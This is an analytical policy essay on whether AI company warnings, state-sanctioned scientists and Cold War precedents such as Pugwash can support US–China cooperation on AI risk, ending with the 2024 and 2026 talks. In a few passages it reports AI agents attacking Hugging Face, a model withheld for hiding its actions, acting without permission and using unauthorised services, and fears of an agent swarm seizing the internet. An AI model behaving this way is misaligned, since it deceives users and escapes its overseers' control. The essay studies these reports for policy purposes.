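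Even where action followed, endorsement may not have caused it. The United States, Japan and Singapore had launched safety institutes since Britain created its own, according to a UK government press release from Seoul. But the United States announced its institute the day it signed the Bletchley Declaration, so the same concern probably led to both. By early 2025, China had created a body in response to calls for a Chinese safety institute, according to CSIS, although it works differently from the British and American ones. China had not signed the Seoul text that called for such institutes. Ministers from the United States and other countries also promised in Seoul to support later scientific reports, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The later absence of an American nominee suggests fairly clearly that the US endorsement did not last.

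Companies did better than ministers on thresholds. At Seoul, sixteen AI companies, including at least one from China, promised to define the point at which they would consider a model's risks unmanageable. CSIS found by early 2025 that many had kept that promise, and Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated such safety frameworks during 2025. However, each company sets its own threshold and can change it. The companies had promised a document under their own names, whereas the ministers had described an "ambition" that no particular government was responsible for meeting.

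## Warnings from the companies that build the technology

Frontier developers set their own danger thresholds and supply most of the evidence that their systems are dangerous. A government that wants to know whether a new model could escape control has to rely heavily on people who profit from selling it.

### Who holds the evidence

Only thousands of researchers develop the most capable models, and most of them work for a few companies, according to *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary by the research centre GovAI of a paper from September 2026. In the newsletter essay *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto judges that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier and that others will find it hard to catch up. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what those two do, according to *China's AI runs on American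 chips* by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours. The United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China.

Outsiders can check some of what these companies report. In 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model found weaknesses in two cryptographic algorithms in about 60 hours, for about $100,000, according to *硅谷1100人签署声明要求政府建立机制控制前沿AI发展速度* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网. A cryptographer who has the algorithm can confirm a weakness in it without using the model that found it.

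Claims about how a model behaves are much harder to check. To reproduce OpenAI's findings on the July attack on Hugging Face, a university would need an unreleased OpenAI model with its safeguards switched off, and enough computers to run tens of thousands of agents. Anthropic reported that in August 2026 AI systems completed 26 per cent of its internal AI research with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier. Checking that figure would require the company's records.

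Most Chinese developers let anyone download their best models, so scientists everywhere can test them however they like. But these models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier, so outsiders can't examine the models that prompt the warnings as closely.

The American government has also restricted access. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing undefined national security concerns, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, explains in ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that such an order can cover foreigners inside the United States as well as users abroad. A Chinese researcher at an American university could then not test a restricted model even as an ordinary customer.

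Environmental scientists depended less on industry for their evidence. The British scientists who reported the ozone hole worked for a public body, the British Antarctic Survey, and NASA could compare their readings with its own satellite data. Government laboratories in both Cold War blocs measured sulphur and tested their methods against each other. University and government scientists could study what CFCs did to the atmosphere without permission from DuPont, which manufactured them. AI companies, by contrast, own most of the evidence about their systems. If OpenAI had misread its agents' behaviour, very few people outside the company could have found out.

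### What a warning is worth

A government that cannot check a warning can still ask how likely the company would have been to give it if there were no danger. By Bayes' rule, the warning multiplies the odds of danger by the ratio of two probabilities:

P(warning | danger) / P(warning | no danger)

Suppose a company would warn with probability 0.9 if the danger were real and 0.6 if it were not, perhaps because its staff are anxious or because it likes the attention. The warning then multiplies the odds by 1.5. Now suppose that warning means giving up a product. The company might hesitate even if the danger were real, so the first probability falls to 0.5. But it would rarely make such a sacrifice without a danger, so the second falls further, to 0.05, and the odds rise tenfold. (These numbers are only illustrative.)

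| Estimated chance of danger before the warning | After a warning that costs nothing | After a warning that costs a product |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 9% |
| 10% | 14% | 53% |
| 50% | 60% | 91% |

It would take six independent warnings that companies lose nothing by giving to outweigh one that hurts the company giving it. Warnings from rival companies are not independent, because their executives react to the same incidents and hire from the same small pool of people. Silence can be more informative than a warning. If a company that warns this readily said nothing, the odds of danger would fall to a quarter of their previous level.

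A suspicious reader might think that the company would warn with probability 0.9 whether or not there was a danger. The ratio is then 1, so the warning should neither raise nor lower the reader's estimate. A government that discovers a selfish motive behind a warning has learned that the warning is useless as evidence, but not that there is no danger.

A costly warning shows that the company believes what it says, but the company may be wrong. People who fear AI may be more likely to join a company that stresses safety, and they could sincerely withdraw a harmless product. If they would do so with probability 0.2 instead of 0.05, a withdrawal raises the odds that the product is dangerous by a factor of only 2.5.

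### Warnings that cost their authors little

Staff at the AI companies published their July letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Infobae's *Empleados de OpenAI, Anthropic y Google piden poder frenar la inteligencia artificial* (2026) points out that they did not ask for a pause. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies within hours, and neither gave anything up by doing so.

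Some signatories had doubts about the idea they were supporting. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. The letter is stronger evidence that people in rival companies want to be able to slow down than that they expect a catastrophe.

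Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must improve their models more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the agents at Hugging Face had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

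Amodei put some of his reputation at stake by giving a date, although it would be hard to prove him wrong about what a swarm could do. He also committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators employee-like access, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. That could hurt the companies if the evaluators find something embarrassing. But Amodei added that pacing need not mean halting training, and that a coordinated slowdown would not sacrifice "commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Readers who judge a warning by what the speaker stands to lose will notice that he expected to lose little.

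In the paper that GovAI summarised, published on 28 September, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) consider what would happen if automated AI research compressed years of progress into months. The 22 authors include the university scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, who signed in a personal capacity. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek report, they acknowledge that limited hardware and diminishing returns to research could slow or prevent this acceleration. They still want governments to be able to limit how fast capabilities grow and to stop dangerous experiments, which would constrain some of their own employers.

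University scientists have less to gain from a company's share price, so their support makes the paper more credible than a company's own statement. But they could not check its most striking figures on automation, which came from Anthropic and OpenAI. The paper also shares names with the July letter, which Pachocki, Clark and Dawn Song had all signed. The paper lists Song under the University of California, Berkeley, while the letter lists her under Meta.

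### OpenAI withholds a model

OpenAI made a larger sacrifice that September, when it cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of the company's safety standards, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by the Korean newspaper article *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대…“지능 폭발 땐 인류 멸망”* (최, 2026). The model reportedly failed to tell users what it had done, went ahead with work without permission and accessed outside services without authorisation.

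This is the closest any company came in 2026 to the costly warning in the calculation, because OpenAI gave up sales while its rivals kept selling. Withholding the model is strong evidence that it misbehaved, but weaker evidence that future systems will escape human control. A model that hides its actions is also a bad product, and a company might withhold it to avoid lawsuits even if it had no concerns about superintelligence.

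OpenAI also paused training after the Hugging Face attack. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said the breach forced the company to do so. Anthropic lost sales when Claude Fable 5 went offline in June, three days after its launch, but that loss resulted from a Commerce Department order, so it isn't evidence of what the company believed.

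Singh (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*, reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Joe Benton had left its safety team two weeks earlier to work on independent evaluations, and said that AI companies were underinvesting in safety. Their departures are good evidence that the fear inside the company is sincere. They are also harder to explain as marketing, since both men criticised the industry that had employed them.

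### Marketing, favourable rules and containment

Many readers attributed the warnings to the companies' self-interest. On 4 June Anthropic published a report warning that AI might be designing its own successors within two years. *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), from a centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, notes that the company had reportedly filed for a stock market listing only days earlier, at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion. Warning that a product is dangerously powerful also advertises its power. The timing is weak evidence of a sales pitch, though, because a company preparing a listing will publish many things around that time, and Amodei had been warning about AI for years.

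Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a stronger objection that does not depend on Amodei being insincere. Karpf thinks Anthropic should not set the pace because it was winning the race and preparing its listing, and he doubts that the industry should police itself. Someone who fully accepts Amodei's account of the danger could agree with this objection, because it is about who should decide.

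Critics accuse the companies that warn about AI of seeking regulation that protects the market leaders by making it more expensive for others to enter. 虎嗅网 makes this point about the July letter, but also accepts that the signatories had seen capabilities grow much faster than people's ability to verify and repair them. Staff of smaller companies such as Mistral and Thinking Machines, which would suffer if the rules protected the leaders, also signed. The accusation is more useful for judging a particular rule than for judging the warning. Placing evaluators inside frontier companies would burden the leaders first, whereas an expensive licence for every developer would mainly burden newcomers.

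Amodei's essay urged Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and warned that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger". Beijing saw this as an attempt to hold China back. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). China's commerce ministry called the essay proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony".

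*Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) describes how the state-run Global Times gathered researchers to make the same case. Xiao Qian, of an AI governance institute at Tsinghua University, pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, director of robotics-related AI research at the Shenzhen Institute, argued that once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure". If he is right, other countries have good reason not to let a few such companies set the technology's direction, even if their warnings are honest.

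These critics could cite several of Anthropic's own statements and actions. In a paper about 2028, the company argues that democracies must lead in AI and should protect their advantage in computing power. In July 2026, according to the software developer Simon Willison, it called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which one company trains its model on the outputs of another company's model. CFR mentions reports that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency for offensive cyber operations.

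But it is hard to argue that Amodei was speaking for Washington. Two days after the essay appeared, Trump called efforts to slow AI part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. Leavy (2026) sided with him in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Some in the West thus saw the plan as surrender, while Beijing saw it as containment.

The evidence favours Beijing's reading of the effects of a slowdown. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind but would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American companies closely. When American companies slow down, Chinese ones have less to follow, so the United States would probably keep its lead. If so, American advocates of a slowdown are sacrificing less than they seem to be, and their warnings are weaker evidence of danger.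 Salib's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) argues that Beijing will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently second.

Distrust of the companies extends beyond Chinese officials. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) translates a viral post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek. Liu Shengyu wrote that he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race", because other companies would build the same systems if he stopped. Leo Gao of OpenAI had said much the same beside his signature on the July letter. Although the two men agree about the race, Liu Shengyu also wrote that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI, two of the companies warning about it, to share the most advanced AI openly and cheaply.

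### Outside evaluators, disclosure and government testing

An outside evaluator can make evidence credible without the company sacrificing a product. Suppose an evaluator would report a problem with probability 0.7 if it were real and 0.1 if it were not. A bad report would multiply the odds that the problem is real by 7, raising a 10 per cent estimate to 44 per cent, and a clean report would lower it to about 4 per cent. This calculation applies only if the evaluator is competent and has no reason to please the company.

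Amodei compares his embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The comparison makes his plan look stronger than it is, because a bank cannot choose or dismiss its supervisor. He suggests METR as a possible evaluator, but METR's short investigation at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack depended on the company's consent. Even legal powers do not guarantee success, since American regulators had staff inside the largest banks before the 2008 financial crisis.

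Chan and colleagues want the law to require auditors inside the companies and reports on how much research AI performs, how fast capabilities are growing and where AI makes high-stakes research decisions. Governments could then compare companies and punish false reports. But officials would first have to define the terms, because a company could raise or lower the share of research it reports as automated by changing what it counts as high-level supervision.

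Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, proposes that companies file plans with a public registry, stating which events would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they would commit. They could also post a bond, which they would lose if a trigger occurred and they did nothing. An independent panel with rotating members would choose the scenarios. Mengesha expects companies to resist, because fixed triggers take away their freedom to decide later, and badly chosen triggers would cause false alarms or miss real harm. A bond also works only if someone outside the company can tell that the trigger has occurred.

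Government testing had barely begun in the United States. An executive order that Trump signed in June 2026 gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary scheme under which federal agencies could examine certain models up to 30 days before release. Infobae reports that the order does not authorise compulsory licensing. The timing is a serious weakness because testing just before launch would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, an accident that happened inside the company during development and involved a model still awaiting release.

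These remedies would do more to convince Washington than Beijing. An American evaluator or agency would hardly seem independent to China, and Washington, which barred foreigners from using Anthropic's models, is unlikely to admit Chinese inspectors to American laboratories. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that the two governments prepare verification measures together. They could start with open models, which anyone can download. If Chinese and American evaluators tested the same open model separately and got the same results, each side would have some reason to believe the other's findings on models it cannot examine.

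## Scientists who speak with their government's permission

Chinese and American evaluators could compare results on an open model only if both governments let them work together. A state-sanctioned expert is a scientist who needs a government's permission for foreign contacts or public statements. Such experts can often reach their leaders, but foreigners suspect them of repeating the official position. Independent experts are easier to believe abroad, but their own government may ignore or punish them. The precondition claim depends on scientists who are trusted abroad and can also reach their leaders, because they must first agree with foreign colleagues and then persuade officials at home.

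The Soviet authorities persecuted the physicist Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, for his independence. *Two Letters to the Pugwash*, a conference paper, examines the letters he wrote to the Pugwash conferences during this persecution, in 1975 and 1982. He wrote the second in internal exile. It did not reach the anniversary meeting he intended it for and arrived in the West only months later.

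### Who chose the Soviet delegates to Pugwash

Formally, Pugwash had no national delegations. The organisers personally invite each participant, and nobody claims to represent a country, according to the science news site Scientific Russia. A leadership group, the Continuing Committee, decided whom to invite (Kraft and Sachse 2020, *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*).

In practice the Communist Party decided which Soviet scientists could go. In the same volume, the historian Fabian Lüscher documents this from the records of the Soviet Pugwash committee. The party's highest body approved the four delegates to the first conference, in 1957. Their leader was Aleksandr Topchiev, a chemist and vice-president of the Academy of Sciences who had belonged to the party since 1932. Two others were scientists from the Academy. The fourth, Vladimir Pavlichenko, officially came as Topchiev's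 aide and translator, but he also monitored the meeting for the KGB.

The delegates carried written directives, which ran to twelve pages for the second conference, in Canada in 1958. They were to stress the importance of Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union had launched the previous autumn, and to say that peaceful nuclear installations posed no danger to health and that only weapons did. Before the third conference, in Austria, they were told to condemn American and British actions in the Middle East. Before the fourth, they were told to demand an end to all nuclear tests and rebut Western doubts about detecting underground explosions.

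Delegates also avoided subjects on which they had no instructions. In October 1956 the philosopher Bertrand Russell asked Topchiev what he thought of the uprising in Hungary, which had begun two days earlier. Topchiev replied that he could not give a correct account, because he had no Soviet newspapers in Wales and the English ones contradicted each other.

The party valued the conferences partly as propaganda. In August 1957 the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, proposed using the scientists' authority to support Soviet demands for disarmament. Within weeks the Academy had collected 198 signatures for a statement backing the latest Soviet proposal, and more than 2,000 scientists had met in Moscow to support a ban on nuclear weapons. Petrova (2025), in *Пагуошская конференция 1960 года в Москве в контексте культурной дипломатии Советского Союза*, found that the Soviet delegation's positions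 at the 1960 Pugwash conference in Moscow fully matched the guidelines it had received from the party.

### What the delegates carried home

The same delegates could bring foreign ideas to Soviet leaders. In 1958 the American physicist Leo Szilárd suggested that ten to fifteen American and Soviet scientists meet unofficially to discuss disarmament. Topchiev took the idea to Khrushchev that June, with the support of the head of the Soviet atomic programme and the minister responsible for it. The party leadership approved the proposal the same month, but the meeting did not take place that year.

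Topchiev also passed on arguments he disliked. In 1959 Szilárd sent Khrushchev a paper defending nuclear deterrence, the "balance of terror". Topchiev forwarded it to the party's Central Committee, but called it a "cynical price list" of cities to destroy and advised against publishing it in the Soviet Union. Soviet leaders, but not the public, could therefore read an argument that contradicted the official policy of complete disarmament.

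This helps explain how American thinking about missile defences could reach Moscow before the 1972 treaty. Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019) point out in *Article Review Forum No. 852* that the Soviet participants in Pugwash did not at first accept that each side should keep the ability to retaliate. The Americans had to work hard to persuade them. If the Soviet scientists had only been able to recite directives, there would have been little point in trying to change their minds.

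How much influence the Soviet scientists had at home is harder to establish. When Topchiev read out a telegram from Khrushchev at the 1958 conference in Austria, some Western scientists took it as proof that the Soviet delegates just repeated their government's position. Topchiev told the Academy he had persuaded them that it instead proved scientists influenced the government. But he was writing to superiors who had to decide whether to keep paying for such trips. Ten days after the conference's closing press event, Khrushchev ended the nuclear test halt he had announced in March.

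### Evangelista's argument about closed states

The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues that a closed state can be both harder to influence and quicker to change. His book *Unarmed Forces* (1999) is about the scientists and doctors who campaigned across borders against the arms race. He had already set out the core of the argument in his article "The paradox of state strength" (1995).

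In a centralised state, only a few people can change policy, and outsiders have few ways to reach them. But once a leader accepts an idea, no parliament, court or hostile newspaper is strong enough to block it. In an open state, campaigners can approach many officials and legislators, but so can their opponents.

Evangelista tested this by comparing Moscow's policies before and after its political system opened up in 1989. Supporters of disarmament had considerable success in the 1980s on nuclear testing and missile defence. After the opening, they were freer to campaign but less able to get their policies adopted. Because he compared one country with itself, differences between national cultures cannot explain the result. But the Cold War ended and the Soviet economy collapsed in the same years, and either event could have changed what leaders wanted from scientists.

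A 1986 project shows how quickly a closed state could act. Gorbachev had stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused, partly because it doubted it could verify a ban. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations near each country's main test site. Yevgeny Velikhov, Gorbachev's adviser, backed the plan. By July, American seismologists were taking measurements in Kazakhstan, close to the Soviet test site, one of the most secret places in the country. By contrast, in the early 1960s the two governments had argued for years about how many foreign inspectors could visit Soviet territory, and never agreed.

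The Academy could not have opened the area without permission from the country's leaders, so in this case its dependence on the state made its promise more credible. The Americans also did not have to trust what Soviet scientists told them, because they had their own instruments. These measured how well seismic waves travelled through the rock around the Soviet site, which American experts needed to know to estimate the size of Soviet explosions.

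The need for permission also limited the project. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, the Americans had to switch off their instruments during the explosions. The project cannot have caused Gorbachev's moratorium, which came first. It may have made the moratorium easier for him to extend, but it didn't persuade Reagan to join.

### China's safety association

If Evangelista is right, Chinese scientists' influence on AI policy depends mainly on whether a few of them can reach the leadership. The China AI Safety and Development Association is the clearest place to look for such access. It launched at the Paris summit in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the British and American safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) is a study of the association based on dozens of interviews and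 hundreds of Chinese documents.

The association is a network of existing organizations, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research institutes under the industry ministry. When Singer and colleagues wrote, it seemed to have no staff or budget of its own, and its website was only in English. Some of its members test AI models, but the association itself does not. Its main job is to represent China abroad.

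| Person | Current role | Tie to the state |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Heads Tsinghua's College of AI | Received a public letter of praise from Xi Jinping |
| Xue Lan | Leads Tsinghua's institute for international AI governance | Advises the State Council, China's cabinet |
| Fu Ying | Leads Tsinghua's centre for international security | Former vice-minister of foreign affairs |
| Zeng Yi | Professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences | Sits on a national AI governance committee |

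Fu does not appear on the association's website, but she announced its launch and wrote that it had government support. Outsiders have not established which part of the government supports it. Singer and colleagues think that the leading figures are sincerely worried about catastrophic risks, and that the party backed them mostly because it wanted a seat in international talks. The association's name suits both purposes, since "safety" comes before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

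Fu's article announcing the association is an example of a sanctioned expert defending a national interest. She argued that releasing models openly, a Chinese speciality, makes problems easier to find. She was answering Yoshua Bengio's warning that openly releasing powerful models could lead to catastrophe. Her argument is respectable, and many Western researchers also make it, but a foreign reader could not tell whether she would have published the opposite view if she had held it.

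### Limits on Chinese scientists

The Chinese Communist Party has several ways to influence what Chinese scientists study and say. University presidents are generally party officials, and Singer and colleagues note that research priorities therefore stay in line with national goals. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and propaganda, argues that the party's political aims for AI seriously constrain individual scientists and companies.

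Colville's main evidence is a set of standards that China's internet regulator issued in March 2025. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 questions to check whether a model's answers are "safe". The standards list 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity. A body involved in the drafting also helped write sample questions in which harmful foreign opinion of China counts as a possible threat to national security. Two scientists who had written about international AI safety with Western co-authors contributed to the standards, so the same people can work on both loss of control over AI with foreigners and political censorship at home.

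A Chinese scientist who discovered that a leading Chinese model had deceived its testers would have to consider how officials might react to a paper that embarrassed a national champion. We do not know how many such papers, if any, scientists have held back. But the absence of such papers from foreign journals would be weak evidence that Chinese models behave well.

Governments can also restrict scientists' travel. In early 2025, American newspapers citing unnamed sources reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, for fear that they might reveal secrets or be detained by the Americans. The reports are consistent with Beijing's earlier control of the Chinese delegation to Pugwash in pursuit of state interests.

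Some Chinese experts have nevertheless described the danger more starkly than their government has. Zeng told the UN Security Council that AI might cause human extinction. Yao gave a similar warning in Shanghai in July 2024. Warning about a danger is safer than criticising a government's response to it, as Sakharov did, and officials may welcome warnings that make China look responsible.

### Limits on American scientists

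American scientists do not need a party's approval to speak, but their government and employers also restrict them. Sachse describes how several Americans withdrew from the 1960 Moscow Pugwash conference during that year's presidential election campaign because they feared "they might be attacked at home" as communist sympathisers. In Sachse's account, they feared their own politicians more than the KGB's observers. The chemist Linus Pauling was then in trouble with a Senate subcommittee for refusing to name his fellow campaigners, and the engineer Jerome Wiesner thought he had better stay away. The organisers had to postpone the conference until after the vote.

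The organisers also wanted Americans who were "well in with government", since there was little point in talking to people Washington ignored. They succeeded with Wiesner, who soon became Kennedy's science adviser. A participant list for the Soviet-American disarmament study group, held by the National Security Archive, shows that both sides could include people with official ties. The Soviet chairman, Mikhail Millionshchikov, was also vice-chairman of the Academy. The American members included Henry Kissinger, a Harvard professor who was also a White House consultant. In the early 1960s the State Department forbade scientists on an official arms control advisory board to pursue bilateral contacts with Soviet colleagues through Pugwash.

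Today company secrecy matters more than government permission, since frontier developers hold most of the evidence. In June 2024, thirteen current and former AI company employees, most of them from OpenAI, complained publicly that confidentiality agreements prevented them from warning about risks. The month before, OpenAI had abandoned terms under which departing staff who criticised it could lose their shares. Staff can still resign and speak, as Jacob Coxon did in 2026, but they lose access to new evidence when they leave.

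Other rules restrict contact with Chinese colleagues. Since 2020 the United States has refused visas to many graduate students and researchers it links to China's policy of sharing civilian technology with the armed forces. Between 2018 and 2022 the Justice Department prosecuted academics under its "China Initiative" for failing to declare Chinese ties, and several of the cases failed. Legislators have also proposed restrictions on joint AI research. These measures may protect real secrets, but they give American scientists a reason to avoid even harmless meetings.

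They also affect the Chinese bodies most interested in safety. In June 2024 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence hosted a discussion at which several Chinese panellists welcomed a suggestion by the US-based physicist Max Tegmark for a Chinese safety institute. The United States has since put the academy on its Entity List, so American suppliers need a licence to send it controlled technology. The listing makes joint testing legally risky, though it does not forbid conversation.

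American scientists thus face a similar dilemma. Employees of frontier developers have the evidence but need their company's consent to share it, while university scientists can speak freely but have less evidence. The important difference is that a company usually cannot silence critics outside it, and rival companies, Congress and the press may listen to them.

### When a sanctioned statement carries information

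When a scientist speaks with their government's permission, foreigners always learn what the government was willing to have said. Whether they also learn what the scientist believes depends on what the scientist would have said if permission had not been needed.

Suppose that officials dislike warnings about AI. A scientist who fears it might warn anyway with probability 0.3, and one who does not might do so with probability 0.02. A warning then multiplies the odds that the speaker is sincere by 15, raising an estimate of 50 per cent to 94 per cent. Silence lowers it only to 42 per cent, because most frightened scientists also keep quiet. Now suppose that the leadership adopts the warning as policy, and the probabilities rise to 0.9 and 0.6. The same words raise the estimate only to 60 per cent. (All these figures are invented.)

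A scientist's warning is better evidence of belief if it comes before the official line than if it follows it. As with companies, a warning is also more credible when the speaker risks something by giving it, which for a scientist may be a post, a grant or good relations with officials. If the scientist states a method and a result, foreigners can repeat the work, so the scientist's sincerity matters less. Whether the scientist said the same thing at home also matters, because a government can use one message for foreigners and another for its own public.

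Directives in the Soviet archives confirm that Soviet delegates to the 1958 conference had orders to say that peaceful nuclear installations posed no danger. A foreigner who heard the claim should have been suspicious even without seeing the directives, because it matched Soviet policy, required no sacrifice from the delegates and dismissed questions that researchers had barely begun to study.

The table applies the four questions to Yao's warning and to the initiative that the association's founders presented at its launch.

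| Question | Yao in Shanghai, July 2024 | The association's initiative, Paris, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Did it come before official policy? | Mostly | Partly |
| Did it put the speaker at risk? | Slightly, if at all | No |
| Could others check the details? | No | No |
| Did Chinese people hear it at home? | Yes | Probably few |

Yao said that AI's makers had found a way to create a new species far more powerful than people, and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Two months later China's standards committee made a much weaker claim, that it could not rule out an AI that competed with humans for control. Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI came later, in a speech in Shanghai in July 2026, according to the analyst Rebecca Arcesati in DigiChina's *Forum*. She adds that it is unclear whether he meant misalignment as safety researchers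 understand it.

But the idea was not taboo in 2024. China had endorsed the Bletchley text, and in 2021 a science ministry committee chaired by Xue had called for AI to always remain under human control. Yao was also unusually well protected, because Xi had praised him in a letter only weeks before. His warning is therefore good evidence that he himself is afraid of AI, but weak evidence of how many other Chinese scientists agree. It is no evidence of how large the danger is, because he offered no estimate or mechanism that others could test.

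The initiative is much weaker evidence of belief. It called for scientific consensus on red lines, as the scientists in Venice had done five months earlier, and for warnings about systems that might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". Two months later the party's Politburo held a study session on AI and called for systems of risk warning and emergency response. This sequence is consistent with the scientists influencing the leadership, but officials may equally have approved the wording in Paris because the policy was already on its way. Nobody took a risk by backing the text either, since it had government support and was not binding.

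Its most technical passage differs between the English and Chinese versions. The drafters asked for early-warning thresholds in English, which implies a measurable level of danger, but only for early warning in Chinese. Neither version contains a number. If the drafters had set a threshold and described how to measure it, scientists elsewhere could have tested Chinese and American models against it without having to ask who had authorised the text.

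## The US–China talks on AI in 2024 and 2026

American and Chinese officials have tried twice to talk about the dangers of AI, and they got further the second time. In Geneva in 2024, the Chinese side dismissed the danger that most worried the Americans. In 2026, the two governments agreed to hold regular talks and to warn each other of serious incidents. If scientific agreement leads rivals to cooperate, it should help explain the difference.

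### Geneva and Peru, 2024

The Geneva meeting grew out of a summit at Woodside, near San Francisco, in November 2023. According to the Los Angeles Times, Xi Jinping and his foreign minister appeared convinced at the summit that the two countries needed an emergency line for AI. In May 2024, a large American delegation arrived in Geneva with high hopes. The Chinese delegates called the Americans' worries about runaway AI academic and quickly turned to export controls. This account comes from four unnamed people who attended, and the two former officials the newspaper quotes by name are both American.

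Those two officials explain the Chinese position differently. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, thinks Beijing cared less than Washington about building AI that matches people at every intellectual task. He thinks it wanted to spread AI through its factories and services, so misalignment and loss of control seemed "a bit abstract". Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubts that Beijing was uninterested in such systems or ignorant of their risks. He thinks China is behind in the race because it lacks computing power, not by choice. Chinese scientists might have changed their officials' minds if Sullivan is right, but if Remler is right, the officials already understood the danger and further scientific agreement would have made little difference.

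Two months before the Geneva talks, the Chinese and Western scientists who met in Beijing had agreed on red lines and presented them to senior Chinese officials. The group was small, and although it included some of China's best-connected AI scientists, the Chinese delegation still dismissed the subject.

In Peru that November, Biden and Xi agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Sullivan called this "a breaking of the seal". The two governments could agree without a common view of misalignment, because a mistaken missile launch would be a disaster whether the machine had unintended aims or a software fault. They also probably gave up little, since few leaders would want to let a machine decide to launch. Sullivan urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the dialogue, but found it uninterested.

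### From Mythos to Shenzhen, 2026

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Spring | Anthropic's Mythos model alarms officials in both capitals |
| May | Trump and Xi agree in Beijing to start new AI talks |
| September, announced on the 24th | Officials hold a first AI session in New York |
| 23–25 September | Trump and Xi agree in Washington on a continuing dialogue and an incident channel |
| 10 November | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent sets out what he expects from the dialogue |
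| 16 November | The US Commerce Department restricts remote access to advanced chips |
| 19 November | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen |

The United States changed course abruptly. In April the White House had accused Chinese actors of copying American models on an industrial scale. As the May summit approached, Aalok Mehta of CSIS saw almost no support among American policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI. But officials told the Los Angeles Times that shared alarm over Mythos had already prompted quiet discussions about an emergency channel.

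Some Americans supported the talks for reasons that had little to do with a common danger. In July, former officials argued that the talks would show Washington how far China had advanced and where it was vulnerable, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). A government can want such information without believing that AI might escape human control.

The first session took place within the two countries' trade negotiations, according to a Chinese Commerce Ministry announcement reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led it, according to CCTV's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). Both attended as heads of their countries' trade teams. Public accounts name no scientist at the session, although advisers may have attended.

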